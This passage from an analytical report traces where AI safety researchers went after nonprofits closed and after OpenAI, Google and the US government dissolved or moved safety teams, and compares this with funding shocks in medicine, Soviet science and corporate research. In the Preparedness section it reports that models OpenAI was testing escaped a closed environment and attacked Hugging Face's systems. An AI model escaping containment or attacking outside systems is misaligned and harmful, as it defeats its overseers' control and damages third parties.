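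Almost all of the fund's pending applications also moved to Lightcone Commons, if the applicants had agreed to share them. That spared them from starting again, as Kettnaker had to when FTX failed, but it did not guarantee them a grant, or a decision before their savings ran out.

Technical research groups are probably closing less often for lack of money. The three nonprofits that shut down all did advocacy or brought people into the field, and even Apart could find money for research projects during its crisis. However, there are no good counts of closures in 2026, and groups whose research funders don't favour may still struggle.

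Lightcone Commons could help some of them. It accepts applications from individuals, companies and 501(c)(4) groups, so an organization like the Center for AI Policy would be eligible. But its evaluators might doubt the value of lobbying, and donors who made their fortunes at AI companies may not want to fund advocacy for laws that restrict those companies. These donors' wealth also depends on a single industry, so a fall in the value of a few companies could again reduce many donors' giving at once.

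## What happens to researchers when a company or government dissolves its safety team?

OpenAI broke up three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026 and, according to the Financial Times, a fourth in July 2026. There is no public sign that it dismissed anyone as a result. Some members moved to other teams at the company, and others resigned, often to do similar work elsewhere. The American government kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it and narrowed its purpose.

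A researcher whose safety team is dissolved has more choice than one whose nonprofit closes. When Arkose ran out of money, its staff lost both their salaries and their project. A company that ends a team can usually still pay its members and has other uses for their skills, so it gives them a new manager and new tasks. They are still displaced researchers, because their old posts are gone, but each can decide whether to stay for the new work.

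Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reports that since at least 2019 OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which was often most of their pay. The public learned of this in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign. Some unhappy researchers may therefore have stayed, and some who left had a strong reason not to explain why they had left.

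### Superalignment

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team less than four years to work out how to make AI systems safe when they are far more capable than people. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the former Future of Humanity Institute researcher. Both resigned in May 2024 before OpenAI disbanded the team, so its closure did not displace them, and their departures probably contributed to it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, as cited by Obsolete, reported that the team never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it.

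The only figures for staff losses cover a wider group than the team. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and about 16 remained by August 2024. He had quit in April and was a critic of the company, so this is an outsider's estimate. He said nobody had coordinated the departures and people were "individually giving up".

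Some of those 14 people would have left anyway, because few people stay at OpenAI for long. Four papers from 2019 and 2020 list 29 OpenAI names, possibly with some repeats, and Obsolete found that only five were still at the company in October 2024. If the others left at a steady rate, about 30% of those remaining went each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose six or seven people in eight months, about half the number Kokotajlo reported. The comparison is rough, because some of the researchers named on the papers had left together to found Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and Kokotajlo says he had already been alienated by the OpenAI board's dismissal and reinstatement of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But ordinary turnover probably explains only part of the fall.

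Goldman names ten of the people who left, including the two team leaders. Other reports give the next employers of four of them, three of whom went to Anthropic. Leike continued his alignment research there. Collin Burns had joined its technical staff by December 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Obsolete reports that he moved six months later to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

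Anthropic suited these researchers because former OpenAI safety staff, their old colleagues, had founded it. The company was already doing similar research and could afford to hire. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, macrostrategy researchers had no other employer of that size to move to.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence and make it safe. Outsiders cannot tell how its staff divide their time between the two, so his move could count as staying in the same field or moving to an adjacent one.

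Kokotajlo said that some of the researchers who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where the company let them work on similar projects, but he did not say how many.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In October 2024, after six years at OpenAI, he announced that he was leaving and that the team would disband. He gave reasons only for his own departure. He wanted to publish more freely and wrote that OpenAI's publishing constraints "have become too much", although he thought some were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the rules. He planned to start or join a nonprofit for AI policy research and advocacy, and OpenAI offered to support the work.

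OpenAI divided Brundage's team. A sub-team of economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Since they moved together and kept their subject, little may have changed for them except who managed them. The company distributed the remaining members among other teams, and Brundage arranged to hand some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

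A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon afterwards, having spent almost three and a half years at OpenAI. In a farewell message, the researcher wrote that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, the same mission would be easier to pursue outside the company. This is the clearest case of displacement at OpenAI, because the researcher cited the team's dissolution as a reason for leaving.

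The Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. Altman announced Achiam as its leader in September 2024, and its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gizmodo guesses that it succeeded Superalignment, but Superalignment did technical research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI transferred all seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. Any AGI Readiness projects that the team had taken over and was still running therefore lost their team for the second time in about sixteen months.

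Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026 after nearly nine years, including about five months in a job the company gave him when his team ended. He told staff that no single incident had prompted him to leave, and he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major laboratories, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarizes a Wired report.

The others kept their jobs, but OpenAI has not published their new assignments, so their destinations count as unknown.

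Reassigned staff at a company are harder to track than those at a nonprofit such as MIRI, which lists its researchers by team. Outsiders can track OpenAI's researchers mainly through their papers, and both Brundage and Kokotajlo complained about limits on what safety staff could publish. A reassigned researcher whose name stops appearing on safety papers may have changed subject or may just lack permission to publish.

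### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

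Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He also said the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

Having safety researchers work beside developers has some merit. Suppose a separate safety team receives a finished model two weeks before launch and finds that it helps users make weapons. The team can ask for a delay or a filter on the model's answers, but the training is over. Researchers working beside the developers might have caught the problem months earlier. However, the safety researchers' objections now go to an executive who is also responsible for research progress, and who therefore has more reason to approve a risky launch than one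 whose only job is safety. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had weakened its safety procedures to release products faster.

Heidecke may have been displaced, since he left as the company put his organization under someone else. Or he may have decided to leave first, which gave Chen an opportunity to reorganize. It is also unclear whether Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI and left in July too, was displaced or chose to leave.

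Some of that summer's departures may not have been voluntary. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), an Axios article, lists them and cites one source who said the company was finally removing underperforming leaders. The article is mainly about commercial executives, so the source may not have meant the safety leaders.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the danger. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. A few weeks earlier, models OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

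OpenAI denied the report, but the Financial Times did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain.

The two accounts mostly agree on the arrangement, in which senior staff each look after one kind of risk, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. The Financial Times reported that they were in existing teams, and Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. OpenAI could reply that Jain has that view, since everyone reports to her.

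The difference matters when one danger makes another worse. A model might have only moderate knowledge of biology but be good enough at hacking to steal the information it lacks from a laboratory's computers. Separate biology and cybersecurity groups could each judge the model acceptable unless someone was responsible for considering both results together. Neither account explains who has that responsibility.

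OpenAI justified the change much as it had justified the merger. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to lead the team, was to focus on self-improving AI.

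Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. On the available evidence this was a reorganization, not a contraction, whichever account is right about the team. A contraction could still follow if people dislike their new roles and leave. CTech, again drawing on the Financial Times, describes frustration and burnout among OpenAI's staff after the summer's changes.

### Where the named OpenAI staff went

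The table lists seven people from the disbanded teams or from the wider group working on AGI safety, including the head of the disputed Preparedness team.

| Person | Team or work at OpenAI | What they did next | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Superalignment | Alignment research at Anthropic | Another company's safety work |
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment | Founded Safe Superintelligence | New company |
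| Collin Burns | AGI safety | Joined Anthropic; the US government later chose him to lead its AI testing centre, then replaced him | Another company, then briefly government |
| John Schulman | Alignment | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab | Another company, then a new company |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness | Planned policy research and advocacy at a nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Joshua Achiam | Mission Alignment | Chief futurist at OpenAI; left in July 2026, planning to work on safe AI elsewhere | Other work inside OpenAI |
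| Dylan Scandinaro | Preparedness | Risks of self-improving AI at OpenAI | Similar work inside OpenAI |

None of the seven went into investment, and none is known to have taken up unrelated work. But five of them led or co-led a team, so the table gives little information about what happened to ordinary members.

The results also depend on when someone checks. In January 2025 Schulman was at Anthropic, which had a large safety programme. A month later he was at a general AI start-up, where his work may count as adjacent to safety. Burns and Achiam also moved more than once.

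### Google's transfer of 90 people

In August 2026, Google announced that it would move a team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its Gemini models, to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The whole team was to move in early September. Its members were not displaced, because they kept their posts and colleagues.

The team tests models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. McAleese's 2025 count included only 30 full-time technical AI safety posts at Google DeepMind, so many of the 90 probably do work that he did not count.

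Several members feared that they would have less contact with the people building Gemini and would no longer know which questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. Some asked to join teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Those researchers had to either move out of DeepMind or resign from Google.

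Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, said it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also said Google would continue to support outside publication, according to Darth Sahara's article for the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). If Google keeps these promises, the researchers may notice little change.

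The worry about independence is still reasonable, because a finding that a Gemini model could help someone make a weapon might support a law that lobbyists in the same division are trying to stop. But a team outside DeepMind no longer answers to the managers whose models it tests, which could make it more independent of them.

In April 2024, Google moved other responsible-AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models, according to its *Building for our AI future*. In 2026 it gave nearly the opposite reason for another move, saying that bringing its responsibility teams closer to one another would strengthen their influence on models and products. Both reasons are plausible, but neither establishes whether the researchers can still see a model early enough to change it.

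### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In his post about leaving OpenAI, Brundage urged Congress to fund the institute robustly.

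The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction uncertain. The new administration was cutting the federal workforce, but it is unclear how many of the institute's staff lost or left their jobs that year.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Verge reported that its focus would shift from safety in general to national security risks, and that it would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Lutnick said the centre would "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

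This change of mission disrupted technical staff less than MIRI's turn to policy did. CAISI still tests advanced models, so a researcher who measures whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons could continue the same work. Someone who studied harms unrelated to national security probably had less reason to stay.

Paul Christiano was one senior researcher who stayed. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center before joining the government. He worked on testing advanced models at the institute under Biden and became a senior technical adviser at CAISI under Trump.

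CAISI's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, and replaced him almost at once with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. One of two accounts of the change comes from the Washington Post, which reported, according to MeriTalk, that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

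A Commerce Department official gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying that the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Both accounts could be true, since White House objections could have led the department to change its mind. If the Post is right, Burns lost a senior government post because of having worked for Anthropic, where three of the four traced OpenAI leavers had gone.

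Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as head of CAISI, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants a law that would make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but an administration could still replace its director.

Christiano has since accepted a seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and sits on the committee that oversees the company's safety and security practices. He has kept his government post through a change of administration and mission. To avoid a conflict of interest, he has given up his work on CAISI's model evaluations and will take no part in its dealings with OpenAI.

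## What happened to scientists in other fields who lost their funding or laboratory?

AI safety closures are too few, and the groups too small, for anyone to say exactly how many of the researchers who left a shrinking group would have left anyway. Economists have answered this question for medical researchers, Soviet scientists and corporate inventors, because they can track thousands of them. The losses were heaviest among people who had no second source of pay or who depended on colleagues they could not take with them.

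### Laboratories whose grants arrived late

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of medical research. Its standard project grant, the R01, pays for much of a laboratory's staff for several years, and then the professor must renew it. Sometimes the renewed funding arrives late, leaving a gap. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to staff when the gap lasted more than 30 days. The study links universities' payment records, which show who worked in each laboratory, to earnings and tax records that show whether those people later had US jobs.

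Counting departures from the affected laboratories would have exaggerated the harm, because doctoral students graduate and postdoctoral contracts end even when the money is on time. Tham and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much an outcome changed in the interrupted laboratories, then subtracted the change over the same period in laboratories with continuous funding. With invented numbers for the share of staff not working in the US, the calculation looks like this:

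| Laboratories | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant interrupted | 3% | 13% | +10 points |
| Grant on time | 2% | 9% | +7 points |
| Effect of the interruption | | | +3 points |

The subtraction removes ordinary turnover and any lasting difference between the two groups. It relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount if all the grants had arrived on time. This would be false if, for example, some laboratories were already in decline, and that decline both delayed their renewals and drove staff away.

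Among staff in laboratories with only one R01, a funding interruption raised the share out of US employment by an estimated three percentage points, from about 7.5% to about 10.5%, a 40% increase. Someone who takes a research job abroad also disappears from US tax records, so Tham and colleagues checked census and publication data. About half of the additional people appeared to have left the US permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year, so few of them can have been continuing their research abroad.

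These effects were larger for trainees (doctoral students and postdocs). Among people who kept working in the US, those from interrupted laboratories earned 20% less than those from continuously funded ones, and earnings fell most among trainees and other staff below faculty rank. A professor often has a university salary to live on until the grant arrives, while a postdoc paid entirely from the grant has to find other work. A professor with a second grant can also use it to keep staff on.

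Three people in a hundred is a small loss, but it followed a delay in funding, whereas the staff of a laboratory that closes have no late payment to wait for.

### A year's salary after the Soviet collapse

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its scientists lost almost all their public funding. Many leading researchers emigrated and thousands of others left science, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002). In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support those who remained. His foundation began with emergency grants of $500, roughly a year's salary.

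Grants usually go to the strongest applicants, who would probably have done better than the others even without the money. Soros wanted to pay people within months, so his foundation skipped the usual review and offered $500 to any scientist who applied, had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, and met a few other conditions, such as a low income.

The economist Ina Ganguli noticed that this rule had created a natural comparison group. She gives the example of two physicists in Moscow who each published two papers in 1992 and one some years earlier. The first qualified because her early paper appeared in 1988, while the second missed out because his appeared in 1987. Neither could have known in the 1980s that the date would matter. If scientists who narrowly qualified later published more than those who narrowly missed out, the grant is the most likely reason.

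Ganguli set out the method in a working paper, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011). Scientists just below the grant cutoff published an average of 1.7 papers between 1994 and 1997, and a grant added 1.9. From 1998 to 2002 they averaged 1.9 papers, and a grant added 2.9. The grant also raised the share of scientists still publishing in those later years by 40 percentage points, from 50%. The final version, Ganguli (2017), covers a programme of more than 28,000 grantees and also finds that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff and kept people in science.

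The 40-point figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Many eligible scientists never applied, and some of Ganguli's records did not match, so being just above the line raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the grant itself, she had to multiply the difference between the two groups by more than six, which also multiplies any error. A difference-in-differences comparison of everyone just above and just below the line, whether or not they took the money, gives a more conservative estimate of 20% more papers a year. She also counted people as having stayed in science only if they published, so a physicist who went into full-time teaching would appear to have left.

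The grants kept many scientists outside Moscow in science but had no detectable effect on whether those in Moscow stayed in science. Ganguli had expected a difference because Moscow offered better-paid work outside science and more opportunities for other research funding. Among Moscow scientists who continued to publish, however, the grant reduced emigration by 32 percentage points.

### Inventors and drug researchers whose employers failed or closed

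A company's collapse also breaks up teams. Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024), in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, used patents filed between 1980 and 2015 to follow inventors at 951 American companies that went bankrupt. They compared inventors whose company had just failed with those whose company failed later. They also compared colleagues at the same bankrupt company, which rules out causes that would affect everyone there, such as an outdated product.

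On average, inventors' output was 3–4% lower in the ten years after the bankruptcy than in the ten years before, and the fall was steepest in the first three years. Inventors who had shared all their patents with colleagues saw their patent count fall by 6% more than those who had shared none, and they were 12 percentage points less likely to be filing patents two years later. They had been the more productive group before the bankruptcy, so lack of ability doesn't explain the gap.

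Baghai and colleagues found smaller losses when former collaborators moved to a new employer together, or when another industrial company bought the bankrupt one. Losses were larger in states that enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Many of the companies survived. Of the 526 whose fate was known after they filed for reorganization, 178 were liquidated, and team-reliant inventors at the liquidated companies did significantly worse. The average loss therefore probably understates the harm of a complete closure.

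Former colleagues can also help researchers find new jobs. Research by the economist Serafinelli shows that when a workplace closes, other firms take the opportunity to recruit its inventors who once worked with their existing staff. Anthropic hired former OpenAI safety researchers in much the same way.

In March 2010 the drug company AstraZeneca announced that it would close its research site in Lund, Sweden, which employed about 900 people. Andersson and Axelsson traced them for Statistics Sweden in *Hur gick det för de förvärvsarbetande på AstraZeneca i Lund?*, using government registers that record almost everyone's job. Of the 880 still of working age in 2013, 780 had jobs, about 20 were studying, and about 80 were doing neither. About 45% of those with jobs still worked in the life sciences.

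Many people therefore left the field, despite the high employment rate. Some would have changed fields anyway, but Andersson and Axelsson had no comparison group to show how many. Others may have continued similar work elsewhere, since nearly 60% of the former chemists working in Sweden were still chemists.

Employers' own counts are less useful. When AstraZeneca was about to close a research base in Loughborough, England, it reported that 380 of the site's 1,300 staff had moved to other sites and about 650 had found new jobs, according to BioSpace's *AstraZeneca PLC’s Loughborough Workforce Find New Jobs*. About 155 others had started businesses, retired, retrained or taken a break. The company did not account for the remaining 100 or more people or say how many of the new jobs were in research.

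### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's cuts to research are too recent for studies of their long-term effects on careers, but they have already displaced many scientists. Between February and August 2025, the NIH terminated 2,291 grants and withdrew $2.45 billion. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* that early-career researchers and women were disproportionately affected.

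Oliveira and colleagues' figures support this only in part. Assistant professors, postdocs and doctoral students held 630 of the terminated grants, or 27%, while full professors held 1,044. The study did not compare these shares with those for all NIH grants, so 27% might be no more than junior researchers' usual share. But counting grant-holders leaves out trainees who were paid from a professor's grant. The difference between men and women is clearer when the grants are split by rank. Women had about 60% of the terminated grants held by assistant professors and doctoral students, but 38% of those held by full professors.

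Government scientists also lost posts. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research outside medicine, has lost over 30% of its staff since January 2025, and the NIH about 20%, according to the American Institute of Physics. The federal civilian workforce as a whole shrank by about 10%. Formal layoffs explain few of the departures among scientists with doctorates. An analysis by the journal *Science*, included in the Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026), found that layoffs accounted for 16% of these departures at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and no more than 6% at any other agency it covered. Counting only layoffs would have missed most of the loss, as it would have at the Future of Humanity Institute during its hiring freeze.

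A volunteer group of former NIH staff surveyed more than 300 federal workers whom the government had fired while they were new to their jobs. A third had doctorates. By the end of January 2026, 21% were unemployed and another 7% had found only part-time work, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *One year after unlawful federal firings a new survey documents the damage*. Of those with jobs, 49% earned significantly less than before. The organizers found respondents through personal contacts and campaigning networks, so people who were struggling may have been more likely to take part.

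Alexandra Avila, a marine scientist, lost her post at a federal sanctuary in February 2025, a few months after starting. She applied for a state job studying rockfish, the subject of her doctorate, and received an automatic rejection. She now does similar work part-time. Daniel Dulebohn, who spent nearly two decades at an NIH laboratory in Montana, left in September and is considering leaving science, according to KFF Health News' *The Week in Brief*.

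A permanent post protects a professor's salary better than their research. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes a 60-year-old Harvard biologist named Eddy who lost his funding and then his team. He estimates that the loss set his laboratory back a decade and says that at his age this is "probably not recoverable". He would like a younger scientist to take over the empty laboratory, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

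### How much applies to AI safety?

The laboratories with one R01 most resemble AI safety employers, which also have few funders and often use short contracts. Junior staff are most at risk in both settings because they have fewer savings and a shorter track record. But seniority protects researchers less in AI safety than in medicine, because few senior researchers at nonprofits have a university salary to fall back on. Even Abram Demski, a well-known theorist, had to look for money when he left MIRI. The estimates for trainees may therefore be a better guide than those for faculty, even for experienced AI safety researchers.

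The Soviet results apply best to researchers with few other options. A year's pay might decide whether a specialist in agent foundations continues, because they have only a handful of possible funders, like a physicist outside Moscow. A machine-learning engineer can find well-paid work elsewhere, as a physicist in Moscow could, so a small grant might make little difference. Nobody can test this with the emergency grants that followed FTX's collapse, because Open Philanthropy judged applications individually rather than using a simple cut-off like Soros's.

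AI safety differs most from the other fields in its demand for staff. Employment in the life sciences around Lund fell from 7,000 to 5,800 between 2009 and 2014, largely because AstraZeneca closed its site there, and American science agencies were all shrinking in 2025. AI safety has been growing quickly, so a displaced researcher should find another job in the field more easily than a Swedish chemist or an American marine scientist could in theirs.

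Demand from industry makes unemployment less likely, but it also makes leaving the field easier and better paid. A safety researcher who goes to work on a company's coding product would count as employed in tax records like those Tham and colleagues used, probably with a higher salary. Someone repeating their study for AI safety would need to know what each person worked on.

They would also need many more people. McAleese's three closures involved 25 posts. If closure affected the people in those posts as much as a late grant affected laboratory staff, it would have put fewer than one additional person out of work.

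## Do closures push people out of the field or move them within it?

Nearly all the displaced people whose later work is known stayed in AI safety or AI governance. But the later work of many others is unknown, so the true share who stayed could be anywhere from just over half to almost everyone. Well-known researchers clearly did not leave in large numbers. The evidence is much thinner for junior and support staff, and nobody has shown that closures raised the rate at which people leave the field.

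### The combined count

The table covers 39 named people from the Oxford, nonprofit, company, and government cases. It includes people who were on a team when it ended, and Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who resigned just before OpenAI disbanded their team. It leaves out people who left for clearly separate reasons, such as Joe Carlsmith and Gretta Duleba.

| Where they worked | Same agenda | Same field | Adjacent | Left | Unknown | Total |
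|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University institutes | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| Nonprofits that ended or lost a team | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Nonprofits and individuals that lost grants | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Company and government teams | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| All | 9 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 39 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. John Schulman, last known to be at a general AI start-up, is the only person listed as "adjacent", while Sutskever is listed as "same field". A stated plan does not count as a destination, so Scott Garrabrant, Miles Brundage and Joshua Achiam are listed as "unknown". Collin Burns is also listed as "unknown" because he has no recorded job since the US government replaced him.

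Several of the seventeen unknowns are prominent enough that one email would probably settle the matter.

### How much the missing people matter

Suppose an institute with 40 staff closes, and a researcher finds that 26 stayed in the field and four left, but can't trace the other ten. The share who stayed is between 65% (26 of 40, if all ten left) and 90% (36 of 40, if all ten stayed). Dropping the ten from the calculation gives 87% (26 of 30), but that assumes they stayed at the same rate as the people who were traced.

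The same method applied to the table gives a much wider range. Of the 39 people, 21 are known to have stayed in the field, so the minimum is 54%. Only Schulman is known to have left it, so the maximum is 97%. Among the 22 people with a known destination, 95% stayed. If half of those with unknown destinations had left, about three-quarters of the whole group would have stayed.

The ranges are even wider for the university group, of which 58% to 100% stayed, and for the company and government group, of which 43% to 86% stayed. The lost-grants row has only three people, too few for a percentage to be useful.

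The minimum also depends on who is counted. Five more people, including Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, left shrinking groups for unclear reasons and have no recorded next job. Adding them would lower the minimum to 48%. Accepting the stated plans of Garrabrant, Brundage and Achiam would raise it to 62%.

Counting whole staffs instead of only the people named in sources changes the estimate more. The Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff at its peak, and the Center for AI Policy had ten. The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team*, an undated page from its last years, lists sixteen research staff and two operations staff, only five of whom are in the table. Including all of these people brings the total to about 83, of whom 21 are known to have stayed. This lowers the minimum share who stayed to 25% and barely changes the maximum.

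That last figure exaggerates departures from AI safety, because several people on the Global Priorities Institute's list were economists or philosophers who had never worked on AI. But the missing people from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for AI Policy, more than thirty in all, were part of the field.

### Why public sources make retention look high

The table has the same bias towards well-known researchers as the Oxford lists. Only four of the 39 people worked mainly in operations, support or advocacy: Tanya Singh, Toby Newberry, JJ Hepburn and Jason Green-Lowe. Two of the four are traced, about the same proportion as for the researchers. But Hepburn and Green-Lowe ran their organizations, and Newberry became a director of Bostrom's new organization. The assistants, programme staff and junior researchers who worked under such people hardly appear.

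Databases don't supply the missing information. In May 2023, AI Watch, Rice's database of AI safety positions, listed 7,982 positions, of which 5,819 had no end date. Some of those people still held their positions, while others had left without anyone recording it. The database lists 363 positions ending in 2018 but only 99 in 2022, although the field grew a great deal in between. Volunteers had probably fallen behind in updating it, since departures are unlikely to have fallen by almost three-quarters.

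AI Watch lists Carrick Flynn and Roxanne Heston, two of the three untraced people from Oxford's early AI governance team, under the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The database's summary gives no dates, so they may have worked there before, during or after their time at Oxford. Still, a second source linked both to related work, which suggests that some people are "unknown" because nobody has looked very hard for them.

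The answer also depends on when researchers' employment is checked. Schulman wrote that he was joining Anthropic "to deepen my focus on AI alignment", according to Fortune (2024), but left six months later. An early check can also miss people who return. Abram Demski had no employer in August 2024, but by 2026 he was again being paid to work on agent foundations.

A researcher's first job after leaving a programme can be a poor guide to their later career. Three of the research scholars who left Oxford's programme in autumn 2020 took jobs at the Future of Humanity Institute itself, which has since closed: Cassidy Nelson, Chris van Merwijk as an AI safety researcher, and Max Daniel as manager of the scholars' programme.

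### How many would have left anyway?

People leave every field, even when their employers are thriving. Suppose, as another invented figure, that 10% of AI safety staff leave the field in an ordinary year. After two years 81% would remain (0.9 × 0.9), so 19% would have left without any closure. If 25% of a closed institute's staff were out of the field after two years, the closure would explain only about six of those 25 percentage points.

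In the table, between 3% and 46% of displaced people are no longer in the field. An ordinary loss of 19% falls well inside that range, so closures may have driven many people out or made no difference, and displaced people may even have been unusually likely to stay.

It would help to know how often AI safety staff stay in the field after ordinary departures, but nobody has measured this. The ten autumn 2020 scholars, whose contracts ended on schedule, are a small substitute. Three stayed at the institute, and Carina Prunkl went to Oxford's new institute for AI ethics. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that Ondrej Bajgar had an offer to begin an Oxford doctorate in autonomous systems and that Ozzie Gooen had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to run his own research institute. Those six arguably stayed in the same field or kept their subject. Ashwin Acharya's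 move was probably adjacent, Xavier Tierney began a master's degree in economics, and two scholars kept their plans private. That puts the share who stayed at 60% to 80%, depending on what those two did. This range overlaps heavily with the one for displaced people, and ten people are too few for a finer comparison.

The Global Priorities Institute also lost staff through normal turnover before it closed. Its list of affiliates includes four researchers who had already left. Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad became assistant professors at Vanderbilt University, Mattie Toma became one at Warwick Business School, and Christian Tarsney went to the University of Texas at Austin. Because they kept a formal tie to the institute, they are likely to be closer to its subjects than the average researcher who left.

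Training programmes publish more numbers. In 2024 MATS, the Berkeley programme, surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, but only 46% replied. Of those 72 respondents, 78% were working on alignment, more than a third of them without an employer. The share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS has since given a figure of about 80% for its alumni in recruitment notices.

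Results from a later MATS survey, in 2025, look better still. MATS received 123 replies and analysed 106 by cohort. About 101 of those 106 people, or 95%, reported working at an AI safety organization. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound. Its written summary gives a range of 50% to more than 80%, which is lower than the range in its table, and MATS does not explain the difference.

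By coincidence, 95% is also the share of traced people in the combined table who stayed. Both figures leave out the people who are hardest to find. MATS alumni are also a poor comparison for displaced staff, since most were starting their careers and had just received training, mentors and introductions. Someone who loses a job at forty has more experience to offer, but may also have children and a mortgage.

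The best-designed count of dropouts comes from effective altruism, the wider movement to which many AI safety researchers belong. It covered all 69 people who attended a 2014 retreat. Six years later, ten of them (14%) had dropped out, or roughly 2.6% a year. One of the 24 speakers dropped out, compared with nine of the other 45 attendees. However, anyone who kept a pledge to give away part of their income counted as still involved, whatever their job. A count for AI safety would need the same method with a stricter test of involvement, starting from a list of everyone employed on a particular day.

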